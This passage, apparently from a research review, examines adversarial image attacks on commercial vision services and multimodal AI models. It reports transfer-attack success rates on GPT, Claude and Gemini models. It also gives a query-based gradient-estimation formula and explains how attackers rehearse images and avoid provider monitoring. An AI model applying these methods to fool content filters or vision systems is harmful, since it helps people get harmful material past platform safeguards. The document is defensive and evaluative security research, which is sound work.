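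*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses a lower threshold, counting a rating of 0.3 as success, which on the scale above requires only a shared theme. Its method, VISTA, covers parts of the source photograph to see how a multimodal model's description changes, then concentrates the alteration on the parts that matter most. In one version, the attacker studies an open model and never queries the target model. On 100 pairs with a budget of 16, this version succeeded 93 percent of the time on GPT-5, 81 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

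The same paper also uses GPT-4o to check how many of each target picture's three keywords the response mentions or implies. On GPT-5, VISTA's responses matched at least one keyword for 88 percent of the images, at least two for 35 percent, and all three for 19 percent. The older M-Attack scored about the same as VISTA by similarity rating, 96 percent to 93, but did much better on the two-keyword measure, matching at least two keywords 63 percent of the time.

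### Results on the newest models

In August 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment* tested its attack, IAU-FOA, on five recent commercial models. IAU-FOA matches groups of similar patches between the two pictures. It also brightens, darkens and tints the image during crafting, so that the alteration depends less on exact pixel values. The test used 1,000 pairs of photographs, a budget of 16 and a threshold of at least 0.5. The other two columns show earlier attacks from 2026.

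| Model | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% | 55.3% |
| Average | 66.7% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

With 1,000 pairs, each rate is uncertain by about 3 percentage points, so IAU-FOA's lead on the GPT models is far too large to be due to chance. Those models were the hardest of the five for every attack.

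The average of 66.7 percent is also a fairer estimate than some higher figures for the same attack, because the researchers did not use the five newer models to choose its settings. They chose several of the settings by testing them on six older commercial models with 100 pairs and keeping what worked best. Against those six models, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5 percent on 100 pairs but 75.0 percent on the full 1,000.

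There are no results for this test at stricter thresholds, but the PRAF-Attack figures allow a rough guess. IAU-FOA's average similarity rating on GPT-5.6-Terra was 0.492, and PRAF-Attack's on GPT-5.4 was 0.494. Their success rates at a threshold of 0.5 were also almost the same. If the individual ratings are spread similarly, IAU-FOA would succeed on GPT-5.6-Terra a little under 20 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.8.

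Newer models are not always harder to fool. PRAF-Attack did much worse on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, but it succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 (76.5 percent) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2 percent).

#### Smaller changes, more reasoning and other questions

O-Attack has even higher rates on slightly older models. The next table shows its success at three budgets, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Budget 8 | Budget 12 | Budget 16 |
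|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0% | 72.0% | 85.7% |

Halving the budget reduces the attack's successes by about a third to a half. M-Attack's success rate fell more sharply on Claude 4.6, from 42.8 to 4.0 percent.

Letting the model reason before it answers does not reliably protect it from attack. Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 44.5 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 46.1 percent with it, while on Claude Opus 4.6 the rate fell from 76.8 percent without reasoning to 74.0 percent with it. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64 percent without reasoning to 70 percent at a high reasoning setting. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives and that later reasoning cannot recover the lost information. That would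 fit these numbers, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the stage at which the error arises.

Simple image processing is only a partial defense. In the 100-pair test against six commercial models, IAU-FOA's average success rate was 85.5 percent without processing, 80.3 percent after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 60.5 percent after a median filter. The attack evidently does not depend on the model receiving its exact pixel pattern.

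One result in *One Attack to Fool Them All* does not depend on a language model's rating of similarity. It measures how accurately models answered questions about the source photographs from VQA v2.0, a public collection of images with questions and known answers. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 69.6 percent on the unaltered photographs to 21.9 percent on O-Attack's versions, and Claude 4.6's fell from 45.2 to 7.4 percent. These are relative drops of about 69 and 84 percent. They are the nearest thing to a misclassification rate for these models, and they show that the answers often no longer reflect the original content.

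### Noise, human raters and repeated runs

Neither Wang and colleagues nor the IAU-FOA researchers sent the models images with random noise of the same size, used human raters, or repeated their tests to measure how much the rates vary. The main results of the other three papers also lack noise controls and repeated runs.

For targeted success, a weak attack can partly replace the missing noise control. In Wang and colleagues' test, the older method AnyAttack had the same limit of 16 as PRAF-Attack and changed the images more, with an RMSD of about 14 compared with about 10. Yet its success rate was at most 1.0 percent on each of the six closed models at a threshold of 0.5. AnyAttack's alterations are not random, but they show that damage of this size rarely produces a description of the chosen picture by accident. Subtracting an accidental rate of 1 percent would hardly change PRAF-Attack's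 60.8 percent success rate on GPT-5.4.

For IAU-FOA on six closed models, CLIP similarity between source and target averaged 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failures, so the successes do not come mainly from pairs that already looked alike.

A threshold of 0.3 may let more accidental matches count as successes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a 31 percent success rate for AnyAttack on Gemini 3.5 Flash at that threshold, while the IAU-FOA researchers report 0.4 percent on the same model at 0.5. The two teams used different photographs and may have run AnyAttack differently, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Accidental successes are harder to rule out in the question-answering test, because it counts any wrong answer and noise alone might cause some.

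Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared the judge with human evaluation on 300 samples and found 93.7 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81. This is good evidence that the judge is not arbitrary. But their cut-off was 0.3, and people who agree with the judge that two descriptions share a theme might still disagree with it about whether they deserve a 0.7 or a 0.8.

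Different papers have in effect repeated one another's tests of M-Attack, and their results mostly agree. At a threshold of 0.5, four papers report success rates of 21.9 to 29.1 percent on GPT-5.4 and 42.1 to 44.2 percent on Claude 4.6 models other than Opus, even though one of them gave M-Attack five surrogates instead of three.

The exception is Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's figure of 9 percent for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their looser threshold should have made it higher than the others. They also report 20 percent for FOA-Attack, a 2025 method, on the same model, while two other papers report 47 and 49 percent at the stricter threshold. VISTA's 44-point lead over FOA-Attack on Claude therefore depends on an unusually low score for the older attack and may not hold elsewhere.

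### Compared with the test on Clarifai

In 2016, Clarifai gave 18 of 100 ensemble images labels close to the target. Success rates on closed multimodal models are several times higher at the usual threshold. Larger alterations don't explain the difference, since PRAF-Attack's images have an RMSD of about 10, a third of the figure for the Clarifai images. The standard of success is not obviously looser either. A rating of 0.5 is supposed to require the same subject, while the graders in 2016 may have accepted "wood" and "outdoors" for an apiary.

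A targeted attack can succeed whether a service hides its labels or has none. The lack of labels may even help the attacker, because a model that can describe anything can also describe whatever the target picture shows. However, Wang and colleagues' attack works less well when the target picture is full of dense text and the source picture has strong black-and-white patterns.

The similarity between the closed models and the surrogates is less certain. Many open multimodal models use CLIP or a similar encoder to process images, and if the commercial ones do too, the surrogates resemble their targets more closely than ImageNet networks resembled Clarifai's model. Results on open models show how much this could matter. Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 87.1 percent of the time on GLM-4.6V but only 28.0 percent on Gemma 3, with the same photographs, budget and threshold.

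## What the tests say about real attackers

How much these success rates matter depends on what an attacker wants. An attacker may want a service to miss something, such as nudity in an advertisement, or to report something specific that isn't in the picture. The attacker may also need to succeed on the first try, without the company or anyone who sees the image noticing.

### What the tests show for each goal

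Making a filter miss something is the easiest of the three. Jia and colleagues got about two thirds of their explicit images past Google's SafeSearch, and Zhang and colleagues got all of theirs past two other detectors. But Li and colleagues got about half of theirs past three companies' detectors with plain Gaussian noise. For an evader, the main advantage of computing an adversarial image is that it has less visible noise.

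Many attackers gain little from making their changes to an image harder to see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an image that people could not tell from the original, and found no compelling example. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping or a re-filmed television screen. A troll who wants objectionable pictures on a social network only needs the content to stay recognisable. Spammers often draw an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle change can help by giving the attacker deniability or delaying detection, but an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can still use an obvious one.

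Simple edits such as added noise rarely produce the specific wrong answer an attacker wants. Adversarial images produced it 18 percent of the time on Clarifai in 2016 and more than half the time on five multimodal models in 2026, though the two figures use different standards of success.

It is less clear who needs a targeted adversarial image. An attacker who just wants a service to return "dog" can upload a picture of a dog. A targeted adversarial image is useful only if a person will also look at it and must see something else. Even then, another method may work better. Gilmer and colleagues consider an intruder who has to pass as an authorised person at a checkpoint with a camera and a guard. The intruder would prefer a good mask, which fools both, to patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

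Most transfer tests measure success on the first try, because the researchers sent each finished image once. The rates vary with the method, from Mao and colleagues' average of 6.4 percent on Alibaba to 94 percent for the best attack on Google. Succeeding unnoticed is harder, because the attacks that did best on Google also produced the worst-looking images.

### The case for concern

An attacker can use a surrogate in place of a secret model. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls the safety companies might expect from secrecy a "(false) sense of security".

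The attacker can do all the computation on their own machine without contacting the service, so the company has nothing to observe until the finished image arrives. Mao and colleagues describe transfer attacks as "more stealthy and economic" than query attacks for this reason. They also consider an attacker who keeps a pool of images that transfer well and uses them when needed.

Attackers also don't have to write the software themselves. Goodman and colleagues offer a free toolkit for making adversarial images, and other researchers have released the code for their attacks.

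Finally, a public interface lets an attacker test images in advance. Suppose a social network screens uploads with a commercial service that anyone can buy. The attacker can open an account with that service, test several adversarial images, and upload only one that works. The social network receives a single image and has no record of the failures.

Rehearsal can turn a low success rate into a high one. If each candidate has a 6.4 percent chance, as in Mao and colleagues' average for Alibaba, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is

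1 − (1 − 0.064)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

With twenty candidates, it is about 73 percent.

### Why ten candidates are not ten independent chances

Candidates made from the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together, because they show the same object and the attacker has often computed them on the same surrogates. Suppose every candidate fails for 92 percent of photographs, and each candidate works 80 percent of the time for the other 8 percent. The average success rate is 6.4 percent, but an attacker who makes ten candidates from one photograph has only about an 8 percent chance of success, because more attempts don't help with most photographs.

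In *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019) took the 100 photographs from the Clarifai test, gave them new target labels, and attacked four public networks with ensembles of 10 or 11 surrogates. The perturbation budget was about 13. If the first image failed, the attacker kept crafting new versions and submitted each one, up to 1,000 times.

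With 1,000 attempts per photograph, the attack succeeded about as often as it would have with two or three independent attempts. On Inception-v3, the first attempt succeeded for 12 percent of the photographs and 1,000 attempts raised this only to 26 percent, whereas three independent attempts at 12 percent each would have reached 32 percent. On the other three networks, success rose from between 47 and 58 percent to between 82 and 84 percent.

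This is close to a worst case for the attacker, because the candidates were successive versions of one image from one search. Candidates made with different surrogates or methods would probably be less alike, and candidates made from different photographs even less so. The 48 percent figure is an optimistic estimate for someone who has to get one particular picture past a filter, because they cannot switch to another photograph as the troll can.

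### What a query attack needs

In a query attack, later attempts build on earlier answers and are therefore worth more. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* gives the details of the attack in which Ilyas and colleagues made Google label a photograph of skiers "dog". They could not compute the gradient of Google's model, so they estimated it. In its basic form, the estimate is

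g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ.

Here x is the current image, P is the service's score for the target label, each uᵢ is a pattern of random noise, n is the number of patterns, and σ sets the noise strength. For each pattern, the attacker makes two copies of the image, one with the pattern added and one with it subtracted, and compares their scores. If adding the pattern raises the score for "dog", the estimate moves towards that pattern, and if it lowers the score, the estimate moves away. Summing over many patterns gives a rough direction for changing the pixels.

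The formula works only if the service returns a score for "dog", and Google reports only its top few labels. The attack therefore had to start from a photograph of a dog and keep "dog" in the list. Every pixel value in the final image was within 25.5 of the corresponding value in the image of the skiers.

Ilyas and colleagues measured the success rate on Inception-v3, where they could run the attack on 1,000 photographs. When the network returned only its top label and that label's score, the attack succeeded 93.6 percent of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. When it returned the label without a score, the attack still succeeded on 90 percent of 100 photographs, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries. They contrast the 93.6 percent with the 18 percent from Clarifai, but this comparison favours their method because Clarifai is a commercial service and Inception-v3 is a public network.

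Juuti and colleagues estimate that the image of the skiers took about 20,000 queries, which would have cost about $26 at Google's 2019 prices. Their next method, PRISM, combines the two kinds of attack. It too starts from a picture of the target class and moves it towards the original photograph, but it computes the directions on public surrogates and queries the target only when the image is within the perturbation budget. A variant, PRISMR, uses a different random selection of surrogates at each step. The table compares the methods on the four public networks.

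| Method | Most queries allowed | Queries per success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, first attempt | 1 | 1 | 12–58% |
| Transfer, repeated attempts | 1,000 | median 1–2 | 26–84% |
| PRISMR | 1,000 | median 11–14 | 75–96% |
| Ilyas and colleagues' query attack | 100,000 | mean 29,000–44,000 | 88–94% |

Against Google, whose labels and training data differed from the surrogates', the researchers had to check every intermediate image. They needed about 500 queries, costing $0.60, to get the same photograph of skiers labelled "Canidae", the dog family. This was again a single photograph, so the method's success rate on Google is unknown.

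A provider has a good chance of noticing the original query attack, because one customer sends thousands of almost identical images that gradually change from a dog into a group of skiers. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, lists rate limits, fees and the fear of arousing suspicion as practical limits on the number of queries. Both attacks on Google nevertheless ran to completion, so any monitoring Google had in 2017 and 2019 did not stop them. An attack that needs only a dozen queries would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

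### What real evaders have done

The best evidence about real abuse of image filters comes from *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019, a different team from the Yuan and colleagues who attacked multimodal models). The team collected about four million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and searched them for pornographic advertisements altered to get past a filter.

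Their search tool first kept images that contained text or a QR code, because an advertisement has to tell people where to go. It then located the people in each image and checked each region separately for explicit content, on the reasoning that an advertiser can't hide all of the nudity without losing the audience. Finally, it ran four detectors on what remained and kept the 4,353 advertisements that at least one detector missed.

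Google's detector caught about 30 percent of the advertisements, Clarifai's 28.5 percent, Baidu's 35.5 percent and an open model from Yahoo 39.7 percent. These figures understate how well the detectors work in general, because the researchers had discarded every image that all four caught. All four missed 35.6 percent of the advertisements, compared with the roughly 19 percent expected if their misses were independent. An image that defeats one company's filter is therefore more likely to defeat another's, even when nobody used a surrogate model to make it.

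The advertisers' methods were crude. Nearly half of the images had added noise, 35 percent were partly covered, 25 percent were at an angle and 19 percent were blurred. About a fifth combined at least three kinds of edit.

The advertisers also had to hide their contact details from software that reads text. Jia and colleagues used this need to evade both image and text detection to motivate dispersion reduction. The advertisers hid the details without any machine learning, by replacing the names of messaging apps with slang, emoji or words that sound alike, and by distorting their QR codes. Of 1,430 codes, 595 were unreadable to a common open-source scanner but still worked in WeChat, the app that the customers used.

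Yuan and colleagues searched for images with almost invisible changes that had evaded all four detectors, and found none. To check that their tool could find such images, they crafted 200 adversarial images against Yahoo's model. All 200 evaded the model, but the tool caught 196 of them. They conclude that the criminals probably relied on a fixed set of editing tricks rather than gradients.

This is good evidence that subtle adversarial images were rare on those platforms in 2018, but weaker evidence about cruder ones. The images that transferred to Clarifai in 2016 had an RMSD of up to 31, which is easy to see, so someone sorting advertisements by appearance could have labeled such an image "noise". The finding may also be partly regional. Yuan and colleagues point out that strict censorship in China gives advertisers an unusually strong reason to disguise their images, and they found only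 six examples among 80,000 images on Twitter.

The advertisers relied on repeated attempts. The largest campaign used 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were different edits of one picture. In one case, 251 users posted the same advertisement a total of 4,171 times. An advertiser working at this volume can succeed even if the filter misses only a modest share of the images.

### Do attackers compute gradients?

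In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) think the same holds well beyond pornography. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

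The researchers then examined a phishing detector that a security company was using. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. They looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

The money and effort an attack takes could explain this, and the number of queries is a poor measure of either. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three put a price on an attack, and none counted human effort.

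Research on image attacks also tends to assume conditions that favor the attacker. Suya and colleagues found that most transfer attacks use surrogates trained on data very similar to the target's. They consider the case with no overlap in training data closest to attacking a real commercial service, and cite evidence that attacks succeed less often in that case. Services commonly return scores for a few top labels, but of the 164 attacks, only the one by Ilyas and colleagues was designed for such responses.

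Fooling a model may also not be enough to cause harm. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. A spammer has to get past every layer, and the system doesn't respond immediately, so the spammer can't easily tell which attempt failed or why. Most tests on vision services check only the returned label and don't try the image in an application like this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) likewise finds that some supposed real-world cases were demonstrations by academics without malice, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

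Attackers may still be using adversarial images. A filter that misses an image usually produces no incident report, so successful evasion could easily stay out of a database. The search also dates from 2022. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for attacks on computer networks, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

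An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that someone attacking a malware detector could make random changes and keep the best ones. The variants in Yuan and colleagues' largest campaign may come from a manual version of this search, though they could equally be meant to avoid filters that recognise exact copies.

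### Defences against images from public models

Some defences make a model's gradient useless to an attacker. Goodman and colleagues cite a 2018 review in which seven of nine published defences worked this way and gave only limited protection. Such defences are especially weak against transfer attacks, because the attacker takes the gradient from a different model.

They recommend adversarial training, blurring uploads and training a second network to detect adversarial images, but their results cover only simple edits. After they trained a model on rotated, greyscale and cropped pictures and filtered its inputs, the share of images with impulse noise that it handled correctly rose from 50 to 95 percent, and the share for rotated images rose from 70 to 80 percent. These defenses would help against the advertisers on Tieba, but the results don't show how well the model would handle images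 crafted on a surrogate.

Transfer attacks may be easier to defend against than other adversarial attacks, judging by an argument from Gilmer and colleagues. An attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model always produces the same kind of image, so the defender can generate such images and train on them. A transfer attack from public models fits this description. A company can download the same models, run the published attacks on them, and add the resulting images to its training data.

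The same reasoning applies to detectors. Attackers have broken many of them, but typically by adapting to the detector, which is difficult for someone who never contacts the service. Zhao and colleagues also trained a network to tell attacks apart and found that the attacks leave recognisable traces.

Attackers can change their surrogates and methods after the company has trained its model, which weakens this defense. They can also test images on the public interface first, though the attack is then no longer blind. How much such training would help a commercial service is unknown, because outsiders can't compare the same service with and without it. Tests of IAU-FOA on multimodal models showed that filtering uploads isn't enough by itself either.

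### How providers have responded

When Ilyas and colleagues announced their attack on Google in December 2017, they published the images and invited readers to try them on Google's demonstration page. The announcement, labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), does not mention any contact with Google or reply from the company.

By March 2019, the image of the skiers no longer fooled Google. Juuti and colleagues attribute this to retraining, but it isn't clear whether Google was reacting to the attack or just updating its model. The service also seems to have become harder to attack during 2019. The researchers needed about 400 queries and a perturbation budget of about 13 in January, but about 500 queries and twice that budget in May. The attack still succeeded, so the updates had blocked one published image but had not stopped the method from working.

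Platforms can also ban or delete the accounts that post the images. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had done this to 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that Yuan and colleagues linked to the advertisements, while 399 of the 472 accounts on Weibo were still active. This works even when the filter can't read the image, but it also affects innocent people. Yuan and colleagues classify 1,676 of the accounts on the two platforms as legitimate accounts that the advertisers had taken over.
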